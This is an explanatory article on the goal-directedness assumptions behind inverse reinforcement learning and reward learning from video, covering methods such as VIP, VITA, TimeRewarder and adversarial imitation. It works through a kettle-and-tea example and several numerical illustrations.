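# Goal-directedness assumptions in learning from observation and video

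## What an observer must assume to read a goal from behaviour

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill, or estimates what someone wants, by observing a demonstrator. The demonstrator is usually a person but can be an animal or another program. Engineers use it because many everyday tasks are easy to show but hard to specify, and they increasingly use video because recordings of people doing ordinary things are far more plentiful than recordings of robots. Methods that try to learn more than the movements usually assume that the recorded behaviour is goal-directed, meaning that the demonstrator wanted something, pursued it sensibly, and had achieved it by the end of the recording.

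A woman wearing a head-mounted camera fills a kettle, switches it on and checks her phone for half a minute. She opens a cupboard, finds plates, closes it, and finds the mugs in the next one. After making the tea, she leaves the cup on the counter and wanders over to the window, and the camera records for another minute. From this recording, a machine could learn her movements, including checking the phone. It could learn that the task was to make a cup of tea, and later make one in a different kitchen. Or it could try to learn something about her, for instance that she would rather read a message than stand idle.

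*From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that train robots on footage like this, first-person video of everyday activities. Such video shows hands and objects at close range, the order of the steps and the changes in the objects. It contains no robot commands, and the images alone are not enough to determine how hard the hand was gripping. The missing labels matter more here. According to *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (McCarthy, Tan and colleagues, 2024), raw video also lacks labels for rewards, for goals and for where an episode ends, and the people in it may act inefficiently or do things of no use to the robot. With those labels, a machine could learn that the phone is not part of making tea.

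### States, policies, rewards and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. A state is the situation at one moment, including where the woman stands, how hot the water is and what she is holding. An action is something she can do next. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so her policy would be a full account of how she behaves in her kitchen. A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how desirable it is in itself.

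A value function instead measures the total reward expected from a state onward. Later reward usually counts for less, because it is multiplied by a discount factor at every step. Suppose the only reward is 1, for a finished cup of tea, and the factor is 0.9. A state in which the kettle is about to boil earns no reward itself, but if the tea is ten steps away, the state has a value of 0.9 to the tenth power, about 0.35. A trip to the wrong cupboard that adds two steps lowers this to 0.28. Without discounting or a penalty for each step, delay would not lower the value, and the person making the tea could stop for hours and still count as behaving optimally, provided she eventually finished it.

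The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

### Cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and learning from observation

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to give higher probability to the action the demonstrator took in each recorded state. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this works "without any assumption that actions taken are 'optimal'". The method is also fragile. In the usual failure, which Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning from Observation*, a small error takes the learner to a state that no demonstration covers, where it has no reliable basis for choosing its next action.

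Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would explain a demonstrator's behaviour. A reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on that reward, perhaps in an environment the demonstrator never encountered. To infer the reward, IRL needs a behavioural model, an assumed link between what the demonstrator wants and what she does. The goal-directedness assumption is part of this model.

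The term "learning from observation" describes the kind of data used, which is states or video frames without the actions. An algorithm may first train an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action that leads from one state to the next, and then clone the estimated actions. Or it may match states by training a classifier to tell the demonstrator's states from the learner's. The learner then earns a reward equal to the logarithm of a ratio: how often the demonstrator visits a state, divided by how often the learner does. Although it is called a reward, it does not estimate what the demonstrator wants. Once the learner visits every state as often as the demonstrator does, the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0.

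### The founding papers

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". They wanted to use it to acquire skills from experts and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also ran into a problem the field still faces, which they called degeneracy. A large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always in this set, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Later work proved that the ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

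Four years later Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the requirement that the expert be optimal. Their expert is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to optimise an unknown reward. Their running example was driving, which they could do competently without being able to write down a reward function for doing it well. They suggest in a footnote that the true reward is perhaps "personal happiness", which nobody knows how to compute from the state of the road. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as having just hit another car or being in the middle lane. A policy's total reward is then the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. If the learner's totals come within a small distance ε of the expert's, its performance is also within ε of the expert's, for any weights of bounded size. The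 learner does not need to know the weights, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not recover them. This result holds even if the expert performs badly, so the learner can copy the expert's faults. For example, if time on the phone is one of the features, a learner that matches the totals will spend about as long on the phone as the expert does.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled imperfect behaviour probabilistically in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The probability that a demonstrator takes a path is proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward, so equally good paths are equally likely and better ones are exponentially more likely. Of all the distributions that match the demonstrator's features, this one requires the fewest further assumptions. They fitted the model to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than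 100,000 miles. For trips not used in the fitting, the model's most likely route between the start and end shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route.

Gleave and Toyer (2022) report in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a descendant of this method, built for worlds in which actions have partly random results, was by then the most popular form of IRL. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is also about travel. Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and route quality rose by 16 to 24%. Travel is an easy case for IRL because a trip normally has a destination and people mostly want to get there.

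### Boltzmann rationality

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, name the three behavioural models that dominate the field. The demonstrator may be optimal. She may maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices varied, which is the causal-entropy model behind Ziebart's descendants. Or she may be Boltzmann-rational, which means that the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). Written out in full:

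P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over every available action a′.

The parameter β sets how reliably she chooses the better action. If opening the cupboard with the mugs has a Q-value of 5 and opening the one with the plates has a Q-value of 4, she opens the mug cupboard 73% of the time with β = 1 and 95% of the time with β = 3. With β = 0, she opens each cupboard half the time.

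IRL applies the formula in reverse. If the observer sees her open the plate cupboard on 27 mornings out of 100, the logarithm of the odds, ln(73/27), is about 1, and this must equal β times the difference between the two Q-values. From the same mornings, an observer who assumes β = 1 infers a difference of about 1, while one who assumes β = 3 infers a difference of about 1/3. In either case, the observer can infer only the difference, not the Q-values themselves.

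A wrong β distorts the inferred size of a preference, but systematic error can reverse its direction. Suppose that someone moved the mugs in the spring and that, over the next hundred mornings, habit takes her to the old cupboard 60 times. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, but it assumes that the action with the higher Q-value is the more frequent one, whatever positive β the observer picks. The observer therefore infers that she prefers finding plates to finding mugs.

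Rawat and Rust explain that in economics the same formula describes someone who always picks the best option but acts on considerations the observer cannot see. The person who opened the wrong cupboard may have been checking for clean saucers. Both readings give the same choice probabilities, so an observer cannot tell from the recording whether she opened it by mistake or for a reason.

What an observer infers also depends on whether the noise is assumed to affect the choice of a whole route or the choice at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues give the case of three equally good routes, two of which share their first turning. Their path-based model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the exponential rule at each junction gives the third route a probability of one half and the two that share a turning a quarter each. A driver who split her trips evenly among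 the three routes would look indifferent under the path-based model and slightly biased under the junction-based one.

### Six assumptions in one

"The behaviour is goal-directed" bundles together six claims, and the tea recording strains all of them.

1. The behaviour has a purpose. The walk to the window may have had none.
2. One purpose covers the whole recording. The phone belongs to some other project.
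3. The behaviour is nearly efficient. She stood still for a while and opened a cupboard full of plates.
4. The recording ends when the purpose is achieved. Here it ran on for a minute.
5. Progress is steady, so that each later frame is closer to the goal than the one before.
6. The demonstrator's policy does not change. Having found the mugs, she will probably go straight to them tomorrow.

These are not fully independent. If someone takes the shortest route to a goal and the recording stops on arrival, every step brings her closer, and steady progress comes free. The converse fails, since a person can advance steadily along a roundabout route. Methods also differ in which of the six they need:

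| Assumption | Behavioural cloning and state matching | Standard IRL | Video methods that score a frame by its distance from the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a purpose | No | Yes | Yes |
| One purpose throughout | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nearly efficient | No | Yes, apart from noise | Roughly |
| Ends at success | No | Only if the ending supplies the goal | Yes |
| Steady progress | No | No | Yes |
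| Fixed policy | No, but a changing one yields an average | Yes | Not directly |

Cloning can copy behaviour without any of the six assumptions, so it copies the detours too. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies on demonstrations of mixed quality, including fumbled grasps and repeated attempts, for four tasks such as stacking blocks and folding a towel. Plain cloning succeeded in 41% of trials on average. Cloning from the same recordings reached 80% when the stretches that were going wrong were given less weight. The individual figures are rough, with only 20 trials per task, and the detours do not account for the whole gap, because the weighting also favours the stretches in which the task advances fastest. Cloning with weights from a more ordinary progress model, which did not treat retries specially, reached 63%.

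IRL returns a reward function for any recording it receives, so it cannot indicate that the recorded behaviour had no purpose. Rawat and Rust mention a trivial reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly, in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. Under this function, the stroll to the window would be optimal. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the demonstrator had a goal.

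Researchers often make these assumptions true by editing the data. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers are trying to reach a goal while efficiently trading off factors such as time, safety and fuel, and they modelled the destination as a state in which costs stop. Because the continuous taxi traces did not mark destinations, the researchers cut them into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab stood still for long enough, which made the end of each trip its goal by construction. They then discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. This filter would tend to remove purposeful driving such as circling the block for a fare, so the 79% result applies only to the trips that remained.

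### What the learning is for

How much these assumptions matter depends on the aim. Skalse and Abate separate two uses of IRL: imitation, where the inferred preferences can differ from the demonstrator's real ones as long as they help the learner perform, and preference elicitation, where they must be the real ones. Recovering the goal of a task, a common aim in robotics, falls between the two.

Reproducing behaviour depends least on inferring the goal correctly. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds even if the inferred reward is wrong, and a learner can copy the woman's morning in her own kitchen while being wrong about the reason for every action.

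Recovering the goal of the task requires more, because the learner must make tea somewhere else, with different movements. It must rank outcomes correctly, with a full cup above an empty one and both above standing at the window. It doesn't need to know much else, including how the demonstrator weighs losing half a minute against leaving a message unread. Detours do little harm if the method treats them as noise, but mistaking the last frame for the goal does a lot of harm, because the learner would then head for the window.

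Inferring what a person values tolerates the least error in the assumption that behaviour is goal-directed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) starts from a long-standing concern in AI safety, that an autonomous system must align its values with those of the people around it if it is to help them without posing unwarranted risks. If a woman looks at her phone while heating water, an observer with other aims might average the glance away as noise, but one trying to learn her values has to explain it. The footage would be the same whether she looked because a message mattered to her, out of a habit she would rather lose, or because the water needed three minutes and she had nothing else to do.

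The two explanations predict different behaviour when circumstances change, which is when a system acting on her behalf would need to know which one is right. Economists who infer preferences from choices also need to predict behaviour in new circumstances. Rawat and Rust cite a model of Danish car owners that was fitted to behaviour under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and built to predict behaviour under taxes that Denmark had hardly ever tried. Two reward functions that explain the old behaviour equally well can lead to different predictions under the new taxes. In the kitchen, the corresponding experiment would be a kettle that boils in ten seconds, because she would leave her phone in her pocket if she had only been filling time.

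## How video methods treat the end of a recording as its goal

A method that learns goals from raw video needs a rule for finding the moment when the person got what they wanted, because nothing in the video marks it. The simplest rule is to take the last frame, since people tend to stop filming a task when it is over. If the last frame is the goal, the number of frames left measures how far away the goal is, so every frame gets a training target without anyone having to watch the video.

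### Counting back from the last frame

Edwards and Isbell (2019), in *Perceptual Values from Observation*, applied the rule in its simplest form. They assumed that when a person completes a task optimally, the later steps are usually worth more than the earlier ones. For someone assembling furniture, a leg screwed into its base is better than a leg lying on the floor, because fewer steps remain. Their recordings contained neither actions nor rewards, so they assigned a reward of 1 to the last frame and 0 to all the others.

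Discounting does the rest. In a recording of T frames, numbered from 0 to T − 1, frame t has T − t − 1 frames after it. With a discount factor γ, its value is therefore

V(frame t) = γ^(T − t − 1).

To train on these targets, the program picks a random frame from a random recording and adjusts a neural network so that its output for that frame moves closer to the target. After enough repetitions, the network can also assign values to frames from new videos.

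Edwards and Isbell then use the network to train a learner in one of two ways. The first modifies Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the Q-value of an action partly from its own estimates for the next state, which shift during training. They replace those estimates with a fixed quantity, γ times the network's value for the next image. The second gives the learner a reward of γV(next image) − V(current image) at each step, where V is the network's value for an image. This reward is zero along the demonstrator's own path, positive when one step takes the learner further than one frame of the demonstration did, and negative when the learner stands still. They offer the second method for cases where the network is wrong about some states, because a learner that maximises faulty values directly may get stuck.

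The tests used mazes, videos of people pouring liquid, videos of people picking things up, and CoinRun, a platform game in which the player has to reach a coin. In CoinRun, both uses of the network led to significantly faster learning than standard reinforcement learning, averaged over five runs. There is less evidence from real video. After training on ten pouring videos, the network's values rose as the glass filled in one new video. The results were much the same for picking things up, after training on 60 videos.

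These tasks were chosen because they were goal-directed. A search algorithm had solved the mazes, and each game ended at the coin. Edwards and Isbell say they enforce the reward "even if a trajectory does not actually end at the goal", but they did not test such recordings separately.

### A pause and a walk to the window

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an eleven-frame clip starts with the woman from the tea recording reaching for the kettle and ends on the finished cup. The first frame is ten steps from the end, so its value label is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. That label is correct if she wants the tea. Two small changes to the recording would make it wrong.

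| Recording | First frame | Finished tea | Last frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the finished tea (11 frames) | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Five-frame pause just before the end (16 frames) | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |
| Finishes the tea, then wanders off for five frames (16 frames) | 0.21 | 0.59 | 1 |

The pause multiplies the value of every earlier frame by 0.59 but doesn't change their order, so a learner that moves from lower values to higher ones still ends up making the tea. The pause causes errors when the network learns from several recordings. If one person makes tea briskly and another stops to read a message, the same opening view has a target of 0.35 in the first recording and 0.21 in the second, and the network learns a value near the average, 0.28. The network can therefore rate one route through the kitchen below an equally good one only because the person demonstrating it paused.

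Wandering off does change the order, because the finished tea is now worth 0.59 and the window is worth 1. A learner standing over the cup would give staying there a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53 and the first step towards the window 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.59, so it would leave. The learner might not even need to make the tea first, since the network sees only images. If the cup is out of shot when the camera faces the window, the view is the same whether or not anyone has made tea, so a learner that walked straight there would get the full value.

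### Distance to a goal image

A network trained this way has one goal built in. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) makes the goal an input instead. Its method, VIP, trains an encoder that converts each image into a list of 1,024 numbers. An image's value for a given goal image is the negative of the distance between their lists. A robot's reward for a step is how much the step shortened that distance.

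The encoder was trained on part of Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video, cut into about 72,000 clips of 10 to 150 frames. The training program draws a random stretch from a clip and treats the last frame of that stretch as the goal, with a reward of −1 for every other frame. The objective pulls the first and last frames of the stretch together. It also links neighbouring frames' distances to the goal, so that each frame should lie about one step further away than the next. As a result, the distance between two images reflects the discounted number of steps between them.

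Because the stretches are random, almost any frame can serve as the goal. If a stretch ends with the woman looking at her phone, that view becomes the goal of every frame before it. This makes some sense whatever she wanted, because if she looked at her phone four frames after switching on the kettle, the second view can be reached from the first in four steps. A user who later supplies a picture of a full cup is asking about a different goal.

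VIP depends more heavily on efficiency. Ma and colleagues prove that the distance to the goal falls at every step of an optimal path, provided that actions have predictable results and the learned distance really equals the optimal value. They then rely on people's videos being close to optimal. If the woman opens the wrong cupboard on her way to the mugs, the number of frames she took is larger than the number she needed, and the learned distance is too long. (Some methods learn values from undirected footage without this assumption.)

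They also measured how often the distance to the last frame rose when it should have fallen. It rose on 24% of steps in their robot videos, each of which shows one complete task in 50 frames, and on a higher proportion in Ego4D. They explain that a 50-frame excerpt of daily life may not show a complete task, so its early frames may not be leading to its last one. The robot videos were also visually simpler, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from how the videos end.

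VIP also used final frames as goals in experiments on a real robot arm. For each of four tasks, the goal was the average encoding of the final frames from about 20 demonstrations. The experiments compared ordinary cloning with cloning that gave more weight to the steps VIP rewarded. The weighting raised success from 50% to 100% for closing a drawer, from 50% to 90% for pushing a bottle, from 10% to 60% for placing a toy melon on a plate, and from 20% to 90% for folding a towel. With ten trials per task, these figures are rough, but success rose on all four tasks. Three of the tasks used only expert demonstrations recorded for the purpose, so their final frames showed the completed task.

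Ma and colleagues name two limits of VIP. A still image cannot express a task that requires following intermediate steps. And because a distance is the same in both directions, VIP treats getting from the goal back to the start as no harder than getting from the start to the goal, which is false for making tea. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) later showed that the training objective in VIP's published code has no lower bound, so training can keep improving its score by scaling up all the distances. It reports that in practice training often arrives at roughly the right distances multiplied by a constant, but this isn't guaranteed.

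### What in the last frame was wanted

Even if a recording stops at the moment the goal is reached, its final frame doesn't identify which part of the scene was the goal. The frame might contain a full cup, a kettle, an open cupboard and a hand in mid-air, and a viewer couldn't tell from the image alone whether the goal was to fill the cup or to open the cupboard.

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, measured in simulation how much this lowers success rates. They studied hindsight relabelling, a common technique that trains a robot on unlabelled recordings by treating later states as the goals of earlier ones. In its usual form, the technique requires the robot to reproduce the entire later state. Even if the task only requires a cube to be in a certain place, the robot must also match the arm's posture, the gripper's opening and the speeds of the moving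 parts. Across five learning algorithms and a set of manipulation tasks, robots trained this way succeeded 24.5% of the time. When the goals contained only the features used to score the task, success rose to 60.6%.

Their own method, which trains on many subsets of features and lets the user choose the relevant ones afterwards, reached 55.0%. In a maze where the state was only a position, all three versions scored between 47% and 48%, which supports their view that the irrelevant features caused the loss. They also plotted the learned distance to the goal during one successful run. With whole states as goals, this distance stayed near its maximum throughout, even as the cube reached its target.

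Both of the better versions needed someone to specify which features counted, because the recordings did not contain that information. Comparing several demonstrations can supply a little of it, since features that vary among the final frames are less likely to be part of the goal. But the comparison does not help with features that never vary. If everyone in the videos makes tea and leaves the cupboard open, it cannot show that only the tea was intended.

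As a result, a robot that has to make tea wastes some effort on cupboards. The problem is harder for a system meant to learn what the woman values, because the last frame also shows the milk spilled on the counter, and she caused the spill just as surely as she made the tea.

### Elapsed time as a measure of progress

A second group of methods drops the goal image and trains directly on each frame's position in its recording. *VITA* (Ziakas and Russo, 2025) labels frame t of a T-frame video with t/T, so the label rises in equal steps and reaches 1 at the end. *VITA* explicitly assumes that progress always increases during an expert's recording.

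When a frame's label is its position divided by the length of the clip, a pause lowers the labels of the frames before it and is itself counted as progress. In the eleven-frame tea clip, the tenth frame has a label of 10/11, or 0.91. If the woman then stands still for five frames before the final frame, the tenth frame's label drops to 10/16, or 0.63, and the labels of the idle frames rise from there to 0.94, so waiting accounts for almost a third of the labeled progress.

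VITA predicts progress from a video and a written description of the task. It takes its image and text features from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and updates a small module after every frame so that the module's parameters store a memory of earlier frames. This memory helps distinguish folding a shirt from unfolding it, but it can also help the model estimate progress by tracking time. Ziakas and Russo found that training on every stretch of each video led to this shortcut, so they trained instead on the stretches that differed most in appearance.

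VITA was trained on a selection of 2,986 expert demonstrations of picking up and placing objects, all with one type of robot arm. Its score is the rank correlation between predicted progress and frame order, where 1 means that predicted progress rises at every frame. VITA scored 0.78 on new demonstrations of the same kind, between 0.61 and 0.71 on folding cloth, and 0.49 on a longer sweeping task. Prompting Google's general-purpose model Gemini 1.5 Pro gave scores between 0.15 and 0.41 across all the test sets.

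The score rests on the same assumption as the labels. A program that only counted frames would get a perfect 1. If someone in a recording finishes the tea and then walks to the window, a model whose prediction correctly stayed at "complete" would score lower than one whose prediction kept rising.

Ziakas and Russo ran two further tests that are less affected by this weakness. In the first, VITA gave higher correlations to expert demonstrations than to each of five sets of recordings made by a heavily randomised controller, although this compares whole sets, not individual recordings. In the second, they used VITA's predictions as rewards to train policies on ten simulated tasks in Meta-World, a standard collection of robot manipulation problems. These policies scored 0.815, against 0.779 for policies trained on Meta-World's own hand-written reward, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

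### TimeRewarder and the view that comes round twice

Liu and colleagues, who presented TimeRewarder at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, give the clearest argument for why time should measure progress at all. Suppose that every state except the goal has a reward of −1, that the goal has a reward of 0, and that actions have predictable results. An optimal demonstrator at frame t of a recording that reaches the goal at frame T has T − t steps left. The best total she can obtain from there is

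−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T − t − 1)),

with one term for each remaining step. Without discounting, this is −(T − t). Apart from its sign, the optimal value of a frame is simply the number of frames left in the video.

The derivation uses both parts of the goal-directedness assumption: that the last frame is the goal and that the demonstrator is optimal. If the last frame is not the goal, the label counts steps to the wrong state. If the demonstrator took fifteen steps where ten would have been enough, the label overstates the distance by half.

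TimeRewarder takes two frames and predicts the signed time between them as a fraction of the whole recording. For frames u and v of a T-frame recording, the target is (v − u)/(T − 1), which lies between −1 and 1. Training uses pairs in both orders, so a step backwards gets a negative number, and samples pairs that are close together in time more often. The robot's reward is the predicted distance between its previous camera image and its current one.

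Training in both orders also stops pauses from earning reward. Two identical images from an idle stretch appear sometimes as a small step forward and sometimes as a small step back, so their targets cancel to zero. The walk to the window still earns reward, because every frame of that walk comes later than the tea and looks different from it.

Liu and colleagues tested TimeRewarder on ten Meta-World tasks, such as opening a drawer and dropping a basketball through a hoop, with 100 videos of each. Robots trained with it learned fastest and had the highest success rate on nine of the ten, succeeding almost every time after 200,000 interactions per task. They also beat robots trained on Meta-World's hand-written reward on nine tasks. Removing the reversed pairs from training sharply reduced performance on two tasks in which failed grasps are common.

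These results are strong evidence that time is a good guide to progress in recordings like these, which came from scripted programs that perform each task directly. They are weaker evidence that the last frame shows the goal, because the simulator also gave the robots a bonus whenever they completed the task, set at ten times the largest TimeRewarder reward seen in early training. The bonus identified the true goal independently of the recordings, and a learner that pursued a different ending would have missed the largest reward available.

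Repeated views can break the method even when the demonstrator is perfect. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches for a drawer, opens it, puts an object inside and draws back. The camera records the views o₀, o₁, o₂, o₃, o₁ and then the goal, because the hand looks the same on the way in and on the way out. The goal is 4 steps away the first time o₁ appears and 1 step away the second time. A model given a single image cannot tell the two visits apart, so it learns the average distance, 2.5 steps.

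The average makes two necessary movements look like steps away from the goal. View o₂ is 3 steps from the goal, so moving there from o₁ appears to increase the distance from 2.5 to 3, and the robot loses reward for opening the drawer. It loses reward again when it draws back from o₃, which is 2 steps from the goal, to o₁. Liu and colleagues propose giving the model a short history of frames, which would restore the true distances of 4 and 1. They list tasks with frequent back-and-forth motion as a current limitation.

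### Labelling the outcome instead of assuming it

Other researchers treat the last frame as the goal only in certain recordings. In *To Err is Robotic*, Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) call it "the common assumption" that an expert's demonstration ends in a success state. They label the final state of each demonstration a success, give every other state a reward of −1, and train a value function to predict how many more steps the expert would need.

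They use the prediction to notice when a robot is failing. If the value function estimates that 20 steps remain, then after ten more steps it should estimate 10. If it estimates 18 instead, the current approach is not working, and the robot withdraws its arm and tries something else, avoiding the positions where it got stuck. This raised the average success rate by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and by more than 50 on a real robot. People recorded the demonstrations by operating the robots by hand, so there was good reason to think the final states were successes. Slow demonstrators would have made the monitor less sensitive, since it raises an alarm only when a robot falls behind their pace.

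When robots practise on their own, many recordings end in failure, so the end of a recording can't be assumed to be its goal. Several recent systems therefore record the outcome of each attempt. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as Edwards and Isbell, with γ = 0.99, for successful attempts, and sets the target to 0 for every frame of a failed attempt. The paper tests whether robot policies trained only to imitate actions already contain information about success, and finds that a simple linear model can predict these targets from the policies' internal features.

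Elapsed time predicts the targets much less well when the data includes failures. The fraction of time elapsed explained only about 3% of the variation in the targets, while the features of one policy, Pi0.5, explained 74%. Zhang and colleagues also compared frames from the same task at the same time step, where elapsed time cannot help, and the model still ranked about 92% of the pairs correctly.

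The company Physical Intelligence does something similar on a larger scale. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train a value function to predict the number of steps to success, scaled so that 0 means finished and −1 is the lower limit. Its first training set contains tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Later rounds add the robot's own attempts, each labelled with its outcome. The value function then identifies which actions did better than expected, and the robot's policy learns to favour them. On some of the hardest tasks, the whole procedure more than doubled how much work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures. *ViVa* (2026) describes another version, in which frames from successful attempts have values between 0 and 1 according to progress, and these values always differ by 1 from those of frames at the same stage of failed attempts.

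Labeling a whole recording as a success or failure solves the problem of attempts that never succeeded, but not of those that succeeded before the recording ended. The woman did make her tea, so an annotator would correctly mark the recording a success, and the window would still receive the highest value. To fix this, the annotator would also have to mark when the task ended.

### Rewards for surviving and rewards for stopping

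Adversarial imitation, the family of methods that includes state matching, has a related problem even though it treats no frame as the goal. Its reward comes from the classifier, here called the discriminator. Many tasks end as soon as the learner succeeds or fails, and the software has to assign some reward to the time after that. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the usual choice, zero, can determine what the learner does regardless of the demonstrations.

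Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action in a given state came from the demonstrator. One common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Because the reward is zero after the episode ends, the learner gains by keeping the episode going. Another is log D, which is never positive. Each step then lowers the total reward, so the learner gains by ending the episode as soon as it can, for instance by falling over.

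Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first case with a three-state example. The demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. For a learner that takes this detour, an ideal discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2 and D = 2/3 for the step to the goal. In base-10 logarithms, the rewards for these steps are about 0.30 and 0.48. The reward for the step back, which the demonstrator never takes, is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is 0.77 for the direct route and 1.06 for the detour. The learner therefore gets more reward for going back and forth, even though every demonstration it has seen went straight to the goal.

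They then removed the demonstrations. They fixed the discriminator at D = 1/2 for every input, which made the reward the same positive number at every step, and trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. It reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning. Doing well in Hopper mostly requires keeping the episode going, so a reward for survival alone produces behaviour that looks like imitation. A good score on such a task is therefore poor evidence that the learner learned anything from the demonstrator.

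The bias has the opposite effect in tasks that reward speed. Kostrikov and colleagues recorded people using a virtual reality controller to make a simulated robot arm reach for a block or push one block next to another. With 600 of these demonstrations and the always-positive reward, the learner failed completely. A third reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative and corresponds to the log-ratio used in state matching. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's clumsy behaviour from the demonstrations, so nearly every step has a negative reward and learners often end the episode early.

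They solved this by having the discriminator score endings too. They added a "finished" state after the end of each episode, in both the demonstrations and the learner's attempts, and gave it a learned reward instead of the automatic zero. If demonstrators regularly finish, the discriminator scores finishing as demonstrator-like behavior. With this change, the learner quickly learned the block tasks from the same human recordings.

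The algorithm applies the correction, adding the extra state, only after checking that the episode really ended. A simulator can report whether the task was over or time simply ran out, but an ordinary video file is the same in both cases.

### The case for short, successful clips

Researchers can reasonably defend relying on the last frame because they rarely use arbitrary footage. The mazes, the scripted Meta-World demonstrations and the recordings made by human operators all show one task, done competently by a person or agent with no other goal in the scene. A clip of a few seconds leaves little time for a second task, and professional operators stop recording when the task is done. For data like these, treating the last frame as the goal closely matches how the data were produced.

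VIP's results modestly support treating a video's last frame as its goal. Distances to the last frame fell more consistently in videos that showed one complete task than in excerpts from daily life, but the encoder trained on the excerpts was still useful for robots. With enough video, averaging can also correct some of the errors caused by recordings that don't end at a goal. For example, if one 16-frame recording ends with a view of the window, that view gets a value of 1 under Edwards and Isbell's formula. If nine other 16-frame recordings start with the same view, their first frames each have a target of 0.21, and the average falls to 0.29. This correction requires that the view also appears far from the end of other recordings. It fails when the error is systematic, for example if everyone who made tea carried it to the sofa and sat down before switching off the camera.

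However, whoever trims a clip decides what the goal was, much as the rule for cutting taxi traces into trips determined where each driver had been going. This is sensible for teaching a robot to fold towels, because the engineers know they want folded towels. It does less to help robots learn from the enormous supply of untrimmed footage, which is what first drew people to video. It also works against anyone who wants to learn what the woman in the kitchen cares about. A clip that runs from the kettle to the cup satisfies the assumption, but to produce it, someone has cut the message she stopped to read and the minute she spent at the window.

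## Learning from footage without assuming it has a goal

A video tour of a rental flat ends wherever the person filming happens to stop. Training a robot to treat later frames as closer to a goal would teach it to go to that spot. The tour is still useful, because a robot that has watched many of them could guess which door leads to a bathroom. Several methods learn what leads to what in this way, without inferring what the person filming was trying to do.

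### Finding a bed from house tours

Chang, Gupta and Gupta (2020), in *Semantic Visual Navigation by Watching YouTube Videos*, collected 119 hours of footage from 1,387 house tours to teach a simulated robot to find a bed, chair, couch, dining table or toilet in a home it had never seen. The tours came without actions or goals, so the method supplies both.

1. The robot moves at random through 15 simulated homes and records 40,000 frames along with its actions. An inverse dynamics model trained on these records then labels each step of the video with a robot action, such as turning left by 30 degrees.
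2. An off-the-shelf object detector searches the video frames for each of the five objects. Frames with the strongest detections get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.
3. Q-learning runs on the resulting records, each of which holds a view, an action, the next view and a reward.

For each record, Q-learning moves its estimate for the action towards

reward + γ × (the highest Q-value of any action in the next view).

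Policy evaluation, a simpler procedure, replaces the highest Q-value with the average value of what the people filming did next. Values counted back from the last frame, as in Edwards and Isbell's method, are also such averages.

The difference matters when most people take a long route. Suppose a robot on a landing can enter the hall or the living room. The bedroom is two steps from the hall, but only one in 100 tours that enter the hall goes straight there. The other 99 go to the kitchen first and take 50 steps. Every tour that enters the living room reaches the bedroom in ten steps. With γ = 0.99, policy evaluation gives the hall a value of 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61, and the living room 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, so the robot goes through the living room. Q-learning counts only the best action anyone took in the hall, so it gives the hall 0.99², or 0.98, and the robot goes that way.

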